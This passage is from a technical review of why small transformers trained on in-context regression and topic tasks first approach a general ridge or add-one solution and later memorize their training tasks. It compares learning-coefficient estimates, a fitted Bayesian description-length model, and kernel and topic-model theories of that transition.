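A model that ignores the context does best by predicting zero, because Gaussian tasks average to zero. With a finite task set, the best such prediction uses the average of the M tasks. In extra runs with finite M, Hoogland and colleagues found that models came closer to this prediction than to zero. But those models had a higher learning rate and accidentally lacked one matrix in each attention layer. The dMMSE predictor also uses the average task at the first position, so a model may learn this small part of dMMSE before it approaches ridge.

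The plateaus do not mark every change in behaviour. Around step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using later examples but kept improving on early ones, and the LLC curve has no stage boundary there.

Carroll and colleagues describe the later stages as specialization to Gaussian tasks, during which the model gets worse on rare tasks with large weight vectors. Tests by Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the model specializes to typical inputs instead. It got worse when the inputs had more than about three times their usual variance, but it kept improving on tasks with larger weight vectors.

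### Why the LLC falls late in training

The LLC falls at the same time as weights collapse in layer normalization, which rescales the transformer's internal activations, multiplying each by a learned weight and adding a learned bias. In the last such layer, many of the 64 weights went to zero. If an activation's weight and bias are both zero, the entries of the next matrix that multiply this activation have no effect on the output. They can take any value without changing the loss, so they add nothing to the LLC.

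The embedding, which maps each input into the model's 64 internal dimensions, also partly collapsed. It started with five independent directions, four for x and one for y. One of them shrank until it carried 2.9% of the variance, compared with about 24% for each of the others. In a linear network, losing one direction before a matrix with 64 outputs would leave 64 weights with no effect on the output and lower the LLC by 32. This calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because the transformer's embedding did not lose the direction completely and layer normalization comes between the embedding and the next matrix. Some attention heads also began to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input, which can make further weights irrelevant.

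The weights collapsed without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in LLC, but they have not shown that it does.

The free energy formula explains only part of this behaviour. When two solutions have equal loss, it favours the one with the lower LLC, but a Bayesian posterior would not normally concentrate on the more complex one first. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) suggests how noisy training could make the LLC fall late. Among parameter settings that all minimize the loss, SGLD drifts from regions with few flat directions towards regions with many, and the drift becomes very strong near the flatter regions. This result applies to small learning rates and a fixed dataset, whereas the transformer was trained with Adam on new sequences and its loss was still improving.

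### Other seeds and Hessian statistics

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with five random seeds, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data. All five runs went through the same five stages, with little variation. The late fall is therefore consistent across seeds, at least for this architecture and training setup.

They also tracked the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, two standard measures of curvature. These did not move consistently with the LLC. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000, curvature rose while the LLC was falling. The Hessian statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

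This comparison shows that the LLC estimates contain information that these curvature measures miss. It does not show that the boundaries are right, because they were defined using the LLC. The changes in behaviour are better evidence for the boundaries, although two of the four are also clearly visible in the loss.

### Spikes at smaller M, no clear spikes at larger M

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training for every value of M. Except at very small M, the LLC curves broadly follow the curve for unlimited tasks. They plateau early and fall later in training. At high M, where models stay at ridge, the curves continue to follow the unlimited-task curve.

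For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC spikes around the critical time, as the tradeoff explanation predicts. The timing matches only approximately, because the LLC should rise while the transformer moves away from ridge, and the critical time marks only the start of that move.

A spike's height also need not equal the difference in LLC between the two solutions. A model halfway through the switch might contain parts of both, which could make it temporarily more complex than either.

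For the larger intermediate values of M, the spike is weaker or absent. The LLC still appears higher than the baseline and remains so at the end of training. This fits the claim that dMMSE is more complex than ridge, but it doesn't show that the LLC rose when the model switched.

The general fall in LLC could hide such a rise. At larger M, the critical time is near or within the period when the LLC is falling in all models. If the switch added 20 to the LLC while the collapse of weights removed 30, the curve would fall by 10.

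Subtracting the baseline would recover the missing 20 only if the collapse removed the same amount from both models. The weights of a model that stores 128 tasks might collapse less, because it might need internal dimensions that a ridge model can give up. The gap between the curves would then open gradually during the collapse, with no rise at the switch. Both possibilities fit the data, so the prediction remains unconfirmed at larger M.

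### Estimates away from a minimum

All these curves depend on estimates at checkpoints where the loss is still falling, but the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum. Elsewhere, the sampler can move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which reduces the estimate.

Cai calculates the effect for a loss that is a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature. Once the sampler settles, the estimate is

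$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\|g\|^2.$$

This value depends on the slope and the tether and does not measure the complexity of a solution. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, it equals −90,000‖g‖². Their chains stop long before settling. Over the steps they average, the same slope would contribute about −73‖g‖², so a gradient of length 0.5 would lower the estimate by about 18.

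According to *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a negative estimate means that the sampler visited a substantial region with lower loss and that the starting point was not a minimum. A positive estimate does not prove that the starting point was a minimum, because the curvature of the loss can outweigh the slope.

The slope could even create a spike in the LLC estimate. If the loss flattens as a model approaches the ridge solution and steepens again as it leaves, the downward error would shrink and then grow. The estimate would then rise and fall near the critical time even if complexity stayed the same. Reporting the gradient's length alongside the LLC would help rule this out.

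Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising for the estimator to work far from a minimum, but they say a sufficiently strong tether gives stable estimates throughout training. Their settings correspond to a tether strength γ of about 67. The tether alone would let each weight vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

Carroll and colleagues also credit the tether for their stable estimates, but a γ of 0.01 barely restrains the sampler. A difference in notation may explain this. Hoogland and colleagues also list a value of 0.01, but for the product ηγ/2, where η is the step size. If Carroll and colleagues meant the same product, their γ would be 400, and the error from a plain slope would be only −2.25‖g‖². In either case, stable estimates show that the procedure is repeatable, but it may still not measure the LLC of a solution.

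Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer a partial theoretical defence. They break a data distribution into patterns of different strengths and show that, under certain conditions, LLC estimates are insensitive to the weakest patterns. The estimator then measures the shape of an "effective" loss that leaves those patterns out. A checkpoint could be close to a minimum of this effective loss if the model has already learned the remaining patterns.

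Chen and Murfet's theorem concerns sequences of discrete tokens, and its conditions are demanding. One condition requires the loss gradient to change at a rate below γ/nβ as the weights move. This limit is about 0.0003 for the settings that Carroll and colleagues list, and would be about 13 with a γ of 400. Even the higher limit may be too strict for real networks, since Chen and Murfet mention a trained image network with a largest curvature of 150. They do not claim to have resolved the question.

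Their result also suggests another reason for the missing spikes. A higher nβ lets the estimator detect weaker patterns. The loss gap between ridge and dMMSE shrinks as M increases, so at nβ = 30 the estimator may miss part of what changes during the switch. It must detect some of the change, since the final LLC remains above the baseline.

### Which solutions govern the path?

The tradeoff explanation assumes that the solutions found at the end of training also determine the path towards them. Carroll and colleagues consider an alternative in which an intermediate solution determines the path while ridge develops, and the final one determines it later. They call the solutions before and after this switch "proto-ridge" and "proto-dMMSE" respectively.

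The difference matters because the final LLCs are estimated after the weights have collapsed. If intermediate solutions govern the switch, the relevant LLCs are those at the time of the switch. The plateau in the final LLC of dMMSE above M = 32 would then be less of a problem, because the LLC of proto-dMMSE might keep rising with M. But the final LLC of dMMSE crossing that of ridge would also be weaker evidence for the explanation.

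Carroll and colleagues see no obvious way to obtain an intermediate solution and measure its LLC. They suggest that future work could try to prevent the collapse and then study complexity during training more clearly. An experiment along these lines could have four steps:

1. Train models with M = 32, 64 and 128 and with unlimited tasks, using several random seeds. Freeze the layer-normalization weights so that they cannot collapse. Check that the finite-M models still approach and leave ridge, and that the LLC of the unlimited-task model no longer falls late in training. Other parts of the network might collapse instead.
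2. Copy each finite-M model at its critical time and again after it has moved close to dMMSE. Train each copy briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, so that it settles. Discard copies whose predictions change substantially.
3. Estimate the LLC of both copies on sequences from the model's own M tasks, using several values of nβ and γ. Use both the standard estimator and the variance method from Cai. A plain slope lowers the first estimate and raises the second by the same amount, so close agreement would suggest that the slope has little effect.
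4. Make the same measurements on the final dMMSE models and on the final unlimited-task model, again using sequences from the M tasks.

If final solutions govern the path, the two copies should differ in LLC by about as much as the final models do. If intermediate solutions govern it, the two differences might not match, and the difference between the copies should better predict how the critical time changes with M.

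The experiment would also test whether the collapse hides the switch, which a clear rise in the LLC at M = 128 would suggest. If the LLC stayed flat or fell across the switch at every reliable setting, that would count against the tradeoff explanation at M = 128.

Researchers could make the test stricter by using the results for M = 32 and 64 to predict the critical time for M = 128 before training that model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

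## A Bayesian model fitted to transformer predictions

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the competition between ridge and dMMSE with a formula that predicts which mix of the two a transformer's outputs should resemble at each value of M and each training step. The formula also trades loss against complexity, but it measures complexity by the length of a computer program instead of the LLC, so the researchers don't need the transformer's weights.

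The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a learner's data and limitations. The Bayesian model's two hypotheses are a memorizing predictor (dMMSE in linear regression) and a generalizing predictor (ridge in linear regression).

### Deriving the log-odds

Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of dMMSE over ridge into how much better dMMSE explains the training data and how much less probable it was before any data.

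For the first part, let ΔL(M) be the average loss of ridge on training sequences minus that of dMMSE. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence for dMMSE would grow in proportion to the amount of data. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a transformer uses its data less efficiently. In many neural networks, the loss after t training steps exceeds its final value by about A/t^α, where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. The sum of this excess over t steps is proportional to t^(1−α), which they use as the effective amount of data. The evidence is then γt^(1−α)ΔL(M), where γ is a constant. If α = 1/2, a hundred times as much training gives only ten times as much evidence.

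The derivation has a gap. It defines the effective amount of data for a predictor as the total above divided by that predictor's own loss. The log-odds then multiply this amount by the same loss, so the loss cancels and the two predictors have equal evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by using a single constant γ for both predictors and for every M. The power of t is therefore an assumption that a good fit can support, not a consequence of Bayes' rule.

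The second part is a prior that favors simple predictors. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it, and a standard prior from algorithmic information theory gives the predictor a probability proportional to 2^(−K). A short program may still be hard for a transformer to implement, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace K with K^β and fit β to the data.

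Nobody can compute K exactly, so they estimate it by compression:

1. Write Python code for the predictor and remove comments and unnecessary spaces.
2. Add any data the code needs. For dMMSE, this is the list of M task vectors.
3. Compress the bundle with four standard programs and keep the smallest result.

Random numbers barely compress, so the estimate for dMMSE rises with every added task. The estimate for ridge is the same for every M. Together, the two parts give

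$$\eta(t, M) = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \log 2\left(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right).$$

The transformer's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two predictors:

$$\hat y = \sigma(\eta)\,\hat y^{\text{dMMSE}} + \left(1 - \sigma(\eta)\right)\hat y^{\text{ridge}}, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}.$$

Early in training the penalty outweighs the evidence, and ridge has most of the weight. As t grows, the evidence overtakes the penalty and the weight moves to dMMSE.

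Since η only increases with t, the weight on ridge can only fall. The formula therefore describes how a transformer moves away from ridge but not how it first approaches it. Taken literally, it would place an untrained transformer near ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude the start of training, until some mix of the two predictors matches the transformer's outputs well.

### Three settings and 72 maps

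Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers in three settings. The first was linear regression, with 8, 12 or 16 dimensions and 16, 32 or 64 examples per sequence. In the second, each task was an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls, and the transformer predicted the next ball from earlier draws. The memorizing predictor infers which of the M urns the balls came from, while the generalizing one bases its prediction on the count of each colour plus one. The third was a classification problem in which the transformer could either recall an item's label or copy it from the context.

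For each combination of settings, they trained 11 transformers with M from 4 to 4,096, mostly for 100,000 steps, and plotted the results as a map of M against training time. They fitted α, β and γ separately for each of the 72 maps, which gives 216 fitted values. Each fit used 80% of the map's points, and they tested it on the rest. The held-out points lie on the same grid, so this mainly tests interpolation.

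They compared the fitted weight σ(η) with a measure they call relative distance, which they calculated from the transformer's outputs. Let d(h, ridge) be the distance between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge, and define the other distances in the same way. Then

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, \text{ridge}) - d(h, \text{dMMSE})}{d(\text{ridge}, \text{dMMSE})}\right).$$

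The score is 0 for ridge and 1 for dMMSE. In regression, a transformer whose predictions are 30% dMMSE and 70% ridge scores 0.3. A transformer equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 no matter how far away it is, so the score is informative only if the transformer lies between them.

In regression, the mean R² between the formula's predictions and the transformers' was 0.97. The correlation between the fitted weight and relative distance was 0.99, even though the fit did not use relative distance. The other two settings gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

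The R² is weaker evidence than it seems because ridge and dMMSE make similar predictions over most of a long sequence. For a transformer that exactly implements dMMSE for 16 tasks in eight dimensions, a rough calculation suggests that the ridge formula alone would explain about 80% of the variance in its predictions with 16 examples per sequence, 90% with 32 and 95% with 64. The correlation of 0.99 is better evidence because it directly concerns the balance between the two predictors.

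All three parameters matter. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed the exponent on t, the formula predicted memorization much too early. When they removed β, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

The gradual pace of the switch explains why β is so important. Write P for the whole penalty term and t* for the step at which the evidence equals it. The log-odds are then

$$\eta = P\left[\left(\frac{t}{t^*}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right].$$

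The switch is more abrupt when P is larger. Storing 256 tasks in eight dimensions at 32 bits per number takes about 65,000 bits, which gives a P of about 45,000 if β = 1 and the code itself is negligible. With α = 1/2, the weight on dMMSE would rise from 10% to 90% as t increased by only 0.02%. With P = 10, the same rise would occur between about 0.6t* and 1.5t*, which is closer to the gradual transitions in transformers. Reducing P to 10 would require β ≈ 0.24. These values are only illustrative, but they show that the fitted penalty is far smaller than the actual description length.

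### Predicting the time of the switch

The switch happens when the two predictors have equal weight. Setting η to zero gives

$$t^*(M) = \left[\frac{\log 2\left(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

As M increases, the penalty in the numerator grows and the loss gap in the denominator shrinks. The outer exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies both effects. With α = 1/2, doubling the penalty quadruples the time of the switch. The time of the switch does not necessarily grow faster than linearly with M, because its growth depends on the fitted exponents and on how quickly the loss gap shrinks.

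Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction in the urn setting. They trained transformers for 100,000 steps at M up to 128, 2 million steps at M = 256 and 10 million steps at M = 512. The time at which relative distance reached 0.5 grew faster than linearly with M and agreed well with the formula for most values of M.

The last two points, at the largest M, departed from the prediction because the transformers moved towards memorization more slowly than expected. This failure is significant because the formula has to extrapolate furthest at the largest M. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which they gradually lowered in this experiment. With a constant learning rate, some transformers had stopped partway to the memorizing predictor. Lowering the rate helped, but the benefit appeared to wear off in long runs. In regression, a similar schedule worked with 500 warm-up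 steps and failed with 5,000. The formula contains neither the learning rate nor the warm-up, so it can account for such differences only through its fitted parameters.

No comparable test exists for regression. Raventós and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues measured when transformers came closest to ridge, and these times grew more slowly than M. This does not contradict the formula, because transformers start to move away from ridge at those times, while t* is the midpoint of that move.

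Like the SLT condition, the formula gives a finite switching time for every finite M, provided dMMSE has the lower loss. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that, for Markov chains, the measured times instead grew as if they would become infinite near M = 7,000.

### Description length and the LLC compared

| | SLT | Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competing hypotheses | Regions of parameter space | Two predictors |
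| Evidence for dMMSE | nΔℓ | γt^(1−α)ΔL |
| Penalty on dMMSE | Δλ log n | log 2 (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), constant over training |
| Source of the complexity estimate | Perturbing trained weights | Compressing code and task data |
| Condition for the switch | n/log n = Δλ/Δℓ | t^(1−α) = penalty/(γΔL) |
| Parameters fitted to behaviour | None, but the predictions are only qualitative | Three per map |

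The penalties differ because the two accounts include different weights. Wurgaft and colleagues consider only weights that implement a predictor exactly. All of these fit the data equally well, so more data cannot change their relative probability, and their total prior probability is a constant. SLT also includes weights whose excess loss is below about 1/n. This set shrinks as n grows, which produces the λ log n term. A fixed tolerance ε in place of 1/n would give the constant penalty λ log(1/ε).

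Urdshals and colleagues prove a related result about codes in which a sender transmits a description of a trained network, then the data, compressed using the network's predictions. Some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by λ log n, up to lower-order terms. The sender describes the network more precisely as n increases, because with more data the extra precision shortens the compressed data by more than it lengthens the description. A description of the network in terms of its own parameters therefore gets longer as the data grows, while the length of a fixed program does not. The theorem requires that the network can represent the true distribution and that the set of possible observations is finite, so it does not directly cover regression with continuous targets.

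Work on Turing machines, an idealized model of computation, also connects the two measures. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketches a relation between a program's length and a learning coefficient. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) defines a local learning coefficient for an individual machine and shows that it reflects the machine's internal structure. For example, correcting errors during a run puts an upper bound on the machine's coefficient. Error correction usually makes a program longer, so a longer program can have a lower coefficient.

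The difference in evidence affects timing more than the difference in penalty does. As n grows from 10,000 to 100 million sequences, log n only doubles, while linear evidence grows 10,000-fold and evidence with α = 1/2 grows 100-fold.

Evidence that grows sublinearly could help explain why the critical time in Carroll and colleagues' runs rose more than fourfold between M = 32 and M = 128, even though their LLC estimates for dMMSE stayed level. With a constant penalty and α = 1/2, shrinking the loss gap by a third would delay the switch by a factor of 2.25, compared with about 1.5 under the SLT condition. The description length of dMMSE also keeps rising with M, which would add to the delay. SLT could also use an effective amount of data, since inefficient learning is a property of the optimizer and is compatible with either measure of complexity.

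Wurgaft and colleagues criticize the SLT account as only qualitative, because the LLC depends on the architecture and nobody can calculate it for the ideal predictors. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit. But they estimated complexity separately from the behaviour it was meant to explain, so the test could have gone against them, with the LLC of dMMSE never crossing that of ridge. The penalty in the fitted formula is harder to test this way because β is fitted to the transformers' behaviour.

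Wurgaft and colleagues also call the simple link between program length and a transformer's complexity a "crucial limitation" of their work. They suggest improving this link with measures that depend on the architecture, such as the LLC.

### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

The free parameters are adjusted to fit each architecture. Transformers with wider internal layers memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. They may be right, but the formula does not predict the effect of width, because they estimated β separately for each width.

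Program length failed more clearly in three of the classification conditions. The compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size and their losses were close, so the formula did not strongly predict memorization at low M, but the transformers still memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues restored a good fit in these conditions by multiplying the generalizing predictor's program length by five. They explain that copying a label from the context must be harder for a transformer than the short program suggests.

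Experiments that change learning without changing program length give better evidence about the cause. In the Markov chain study, researchers slowed the learning of one generalizing circuit by scaling its gradients, without altering what the network computes. This roughly doubled the smallest M at which the corresponding solution appeared, while the ideal predictors' losses and program lengths stayed the same. Turnbull and Simon kept M at 256 and found that transformers memorized later, or not at all, when the task set's statistics were closer to a Gaussian's, although the set contained just as many numbers to store.

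The fit also covers only sequences from the training distribution, while transient ridge is a pattern in out-of-distribution loss. Extending the fit to out-of-distribution sequences would be a useful test. Ridge is the best predictor on Gaussian tasks, so a mix of ridge and dMMSE with weight p on dMMSE should have p² times dMMSE's excess loss over ridge. The weights fitted on training sequences would then predict how the out-of-distribution loss rises, with no further parameters to fit.

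## Solvable models of the same competition

Two papers from late 2026 derive the rise and fall of the general solution from the statistics of the training data, one for documents drawn from a fixed set of topics and the other for the regression task itself. Neither derivation requires estimating the LLC by sampling, which Carroll and colleagues have to do, or fitting three parameters to each map, which Wurgaft and colleagues have to do.

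### Documents drawn from M topics

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, treat the urn problem from the previous section as a model of text. A topic is a list of probabilities for the V words of a vocabulary. They draw M topics uniformly at random and keep them fixed. For each document, they pick one topic and draw T words from it independently. The model has to predict each word from the ones before it.

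The memorizing ("specialised") predictor infers which of the M topics a document comes from. Each word provides about one nat (1.44 bits) of evidence against a wrong topic, so the predictor needs roughly log M words, or about six for M = 512. The general predictor is the add-one rule. After t words, it gives word a the probability (count of a + 1)/(t + V). It has to estimate V − 1 free probabilities from the document alone, which in long documents adds about (V − 1)/(2t) nats per word to its loss.

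How many documents does it take to learn the topics? Cagnetta and Christensen answer this for an ideal Bayesian learner that knows M and V but not the topics. Suppose that documents are long enough to reveal their topics. The learner then has about nT/M training words from each topic. Estimating V − 1 probabilities from m words costs (V − 1)/(2m), and substituting m = nT/M gives

$$\text{excess loss per word} \approx \frac{M(V-1)}{2nT}.$$

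Their proof is more general. The learner's excess loss on the next document equals the information that document adds about the topics. By a classical result for regular models, n documents carry ½M(V − 1) log n nats of this information, plus a constant. The next document therefore adds about M(V − 1)/(2n) nats, and dividing by T gives the formula. The total also has a small remainder, which could fluctuate enough to make this approximation fail. They rule this out by proving that the excess loss never rises with n.

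The excess depends on nT/(MV), the number of training words per unknown probability. Specialization should therefore come at around n = MV/T documents.

The general solution has a different scale. Apart from normalization, the add-one rule is a linear map from word counts to probabilities. A linear map of this kind has about V² entries, and a learner that estimates them pays an excess of about V²/(2nT) per word. This is worthwhile once the cost falls below G, the average gain of the add-one rule over a uniform guess, which happens at

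$$n \approx \frac{V^2}{2TG}.$$

M does not appear in this expression. For V = 32, M = 512 and T = 128, their exact formula for G gives about 0.23 nats per word, so the general solution should appear at about 17 documents and specialization at about 128. Raising M to 2,048 would move specialization to 512 documents, but the general solution would still appear at about 17. If M is well below V/(2G), which is about 69 here, there is no range of document counts in which the general solution is favored.

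### Transformers on the predicted scales

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers with Adam on many combinations of V, M and T. On the training topics, the loss curves for different V and M are far apart when plotted against n but fall onto one curve when plotted against nT/(MV). The tail of that curve decreases in inverse proportion to nT/(MV), as the formula predicts. On new topics, the loss first falls and then climbs steeply, and the climbs also line up when plotted against nT/(MV). The initial fall doesn't depend on M, and it lines up across vocabularies and document lengths when n is divided by V²/G.

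The rescaling has no fitted parameters, so this is a harder test than the one Wurgaft and colleagues applied to their formula. The test also rules out classical spectral methods, which reconstruct topics from how often words occur together, as the way the transformers learned. Those methods need a number of samples that grows as M², while the transformers needed a number proportional to M, like the ideal learner.

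The theory is less precise about where on the curve the change happens. At n = 128 in the example, the formula gives an excess of 0.48 nats per word. That is more than the 0.41 nats separating a uniform guess from full knowledge of the topic, so the formula cannot apply yet. The predicted excess falls below about 0.13 nats, the gap between the add-one rule and the memorizing predictor, only near n = 490. The collapse of the curves confirms how the change scales with M, V and T, but MV/T is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of where it happens.

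The experiments also vary the number of training documents, n, whereas transient ridge concerns a single network that gains the general solution and then loses it during training. For each n, Cagnetta and Christensen trained a separate set of networks with repeated passes over a fixed collection of n documents. They chose the width, batch size, learning rate and training length separately for each setting, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The curves therefore show what the best network learns from n documents. Cagnetta and Christensen leave training dynamics as an open problem.

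### The log n term in the topic model

The information total ½M(V − 1) log n has the same form as the complexity term λ log n in the free energy. The topic table has M(V − 1) free parameters, and a regular model's λ is half its parameter count, so λ = ½M(V − 1), which is 7,936 in the example. Cagnetta and Christensen's law, stated per document, is the excess loss of λ/n that SLT predicts for the next example.

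The first solvable model uses the SLT formula only in the special case of a regular model. The model is regular because the learner knows M exactly and the documents determine the topics up to relabelling. It would be singular if the learner had more topics than the data contain. Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, solved the smallest such case, a two-topic model of documents that all come from one topic. With 32 words, this model has 63 parameters. If it were regular, λ would be half of that, 31.5, but λ is 16. A transformer does not know M, so its complexity need not be half the parameter count of the topic table.

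Cagnetta and Christensen's λ is for a model whose parameters are the topics, whereas Carroll and colleagues estimated a coefficient for a transformer's weights. The two could behave differently as M grows. The equivalent count for regression, Md/2, quadruples between M = 32 and M = 128, while the transformer estimates stay level over that range.

The topic model also shows that dropping constants can make the switching condition inaccurate by a large factor. With λ = 7,936 for the topic table, about 512 for the linear map and a loss gap of about 16 nats per document, the condition puts the switch near n = 3,800, roughly 30 times MV/T, the scale at which specialization begins. The discrepancy comes from the bounded term of the free energy, which the condition leaves out. When documents reveal their topics, a rough calculation shows that including this term changes λ log n to approximately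 λ log(nT/MV).

Before training, the ideal learner's prior over topics is the distribution the topics are drawn from, so it predicts exactly by the add-one rule. Its average loss only falls as it sees more documents. On average, its total loss over any number of documents never exceeds the add-one rule's, so the evidence never favours the general rule over an unknown table of topics. In this learner, the general solution is what the memorizer predicts before it has learned any topics. By the same reasoning, a regression learner with a Gaussian prior over M unknown tasks would start at ridge and end at dMMSE.

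A transformer has no such prior and has to learn the add-one rule first. Cagnetta and Christensen explain that stage by comparing the costs of two separate families of predictors. They acknowledge that they have not proved the cost estimate for the linear map applies to a transformer.

### Learning the memorizing solution piece by piece

Turnbull and Simon reach a similar conclusion for regression with a learner that has no prior over tasks. They study kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. Training changes only the weights. In a neural network, training usually changes the functions too, which is called feature learning.

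Kernel regression learns some parts of its target much sooner than others. The kernel assigns each function an eigenvalue, and functions with large eigenvalues need fewer samples. For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon consider, which treat all directions of the input alike, the eigenvalues that matter fall with polynomial degree. The target here is dMMSE. They work out its polynomial pieces for a context of K examples followed by a query x:

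- **Degree one** is the average training task applied to the query.
- **Degree three** is built from the sum of yᵢxᵢᵀx over the examples. Each term multiplies a label, an input and the query.
- **Degrees five, seven and above** multiply several sums over the examples and pull the estimate towards particular training tasks. Even degrees contribute nothing.

The learner acquires these pieces in this order as n grows. It needs roughly K²d²/2 sequences to reach the degree-three piece, because about that many quadratic functions have larger eigenvalues and it has to fit them first, even though the target does not contain them.

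The degree-three piece resembles ridge when there are many more examples than dimensions. Ridge multiplies the sum of yᵢxᵢ by the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I. With that many examples, XᵀX is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the inverse mostly rescales the sum.

The resemblance is loose at the sizes used in the transformer experiments. On average, the degree-three piece recovers a fraction K/(K + d + 1) of the true task, which is 62.5% for d = 8 dimensions and K = 15 examples. Turnbull and Simon's coefficients imply a squared error of about 3 at these sizes, out of a possible 8, compared with about 0.3 for ridge. Panwar and colleagues' transformer with M = 256 matched ridge at every context length, so it must have learned much more of ridge than this piece before it began to memorize. Turnbull and Simon identify a degree-five function that raises the recovered fraction to 84%, and conjecture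 that networks with feature learning often learn it early when the task set has little skewness.

The statistics of the task set give a more exact connection. As the first section explained, replacing the M tasks in dMMSE with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives a version of ridge. The difference between dMMSE and this version of ridge depends on the task set's higher cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The third cumulant describes skewness, and the fourth, kurtosis, describes how heavy the tails are. Turnbull and Simon prove that the third cumulant first appears in full at degree five and the fourth at degree seven.

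This explains why the number of tasks, M, matters without appealing to storage. An exact Gaussian has no nonzero cumulants beyond the second, but a random set of M tasks has some by chance, and their entries shrink as M^(−1/2). With more tasks, the terms responsible for memorization are smaller, so the learner picks them up later.

The exact kernel experiments stopped at about 50,000 sequences, too few to reach the memorizing stage, so the final rise in error is only a prediction for them. Turnbull and Simon observed the whole course of transience in a related model, a network whose first layer is random and frozen, which keeps its features fixed. With d = 4, five examples and M = 8, the network's error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million sequences, as it learned the degree-three piece, and rose again after about ten million, as the degree-five piece grew.

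### Changing the tasks without changing M

If higher cumulants drive memorization, a very small task set could support generalization as long as it has the right statistics. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four three-dimensional tasks chosen to have mean zero and identity covariance, which forces them to be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The frozen-feature network started to fit the degree-three piece at about a million sequences and then predicted almost perfectly on new tasks. It showed no sign of memorizing in a run of nearly a billion sequences, though Turnbull and Simon expect it eventually would.

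Four tasks is an extreme case for any account based on M alone, but the result doesn't distinguish the paper's account from the SLT account. With 96 examples in context and a noise variance of 0.05, the ridge estimate has an excess error of only about 0.0016, so the memorizing solution could improve the loss by no more than that. Under the SLT condition, such a small loss gap also implies a late switch.

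Their transformer experiment is more informative. They trained 12-layer transformers on M = 256 tasks, with Raventós and colleagues' usual dimension, sequence length and noise variance. All the task sets had mean zero and identity covariance but differed in their higher cumulants. Each size below is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

| Task set | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | What the transformer did |
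|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian draws | 1.6 | 5.2–5.7 | Approached ridge, then memorized |
| Symmetric, kurtosis reduced | 0 | 2.4 | Approached ridge, memorized later |
| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | 0 | At most 0.002 | Approached ridge and stayed there |

In the symmetric sets, every task has a partner with the opposite sign, which cancels the odd cumulants. The first two rows therefore differ in skewness as well as kurtosis. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because both sets are symmetric and Turnbull and Simon also kept the sets' sixth-order statistics small.

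The model that stayed there was trained for 300,000 steps of 64 sequences, or about 19 million sequences, an eighth as many as in Carroll and colleagues' runs. Turnbull and Simon expect the remaining cumulants to cause memorization much later. Even so, the experiment changes the timing while holding M fixed, unlike the LLC measurements and the fitted Bayesian formula. It also used a constant learning rate from the first step, so transience does not depend on the rising learning rate in Carroll and colleagues' runs.

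### Is ridge a rival solution or an early stage?

Turnbull and Simon conclude that a generalizing model is one that underfits the memorizing solution. On this view, ridge is an underfit version of dMMSE, which the model reaches before it learns the finer statistics of the task set, rather than a competing solution.

Kernel regression has a transient ridge solution, which shows that transience requires neither singular geometry nor a switch between two regions of parameter space. Its loss is a quadratic function of the weights, so it has no separate ridge minimum for the posterior to move away from. The curvature is the same at every setting of the weights, so complexity cannot rise on the way from ridge to dMMSE.

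The early-stage view also addresses two earlier difficulties. The first was that ridge is not a local minimum among predictors, but it doesn't need to be one if it is only a slow stretch on the way to dMMSE. The second was Wurgaft and colleagues' question of why an underfitting model should resemble ridge in particular. The answer would be that a learner picks up the mean and covariance first, and a predictor that uses only those statistics is ridge.

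This account still includes a tradeoff between loss and simplicity, but it measures simplicity by eigenvalues instead of the LLC. It drops the idea that two distinct solutions exist at once.

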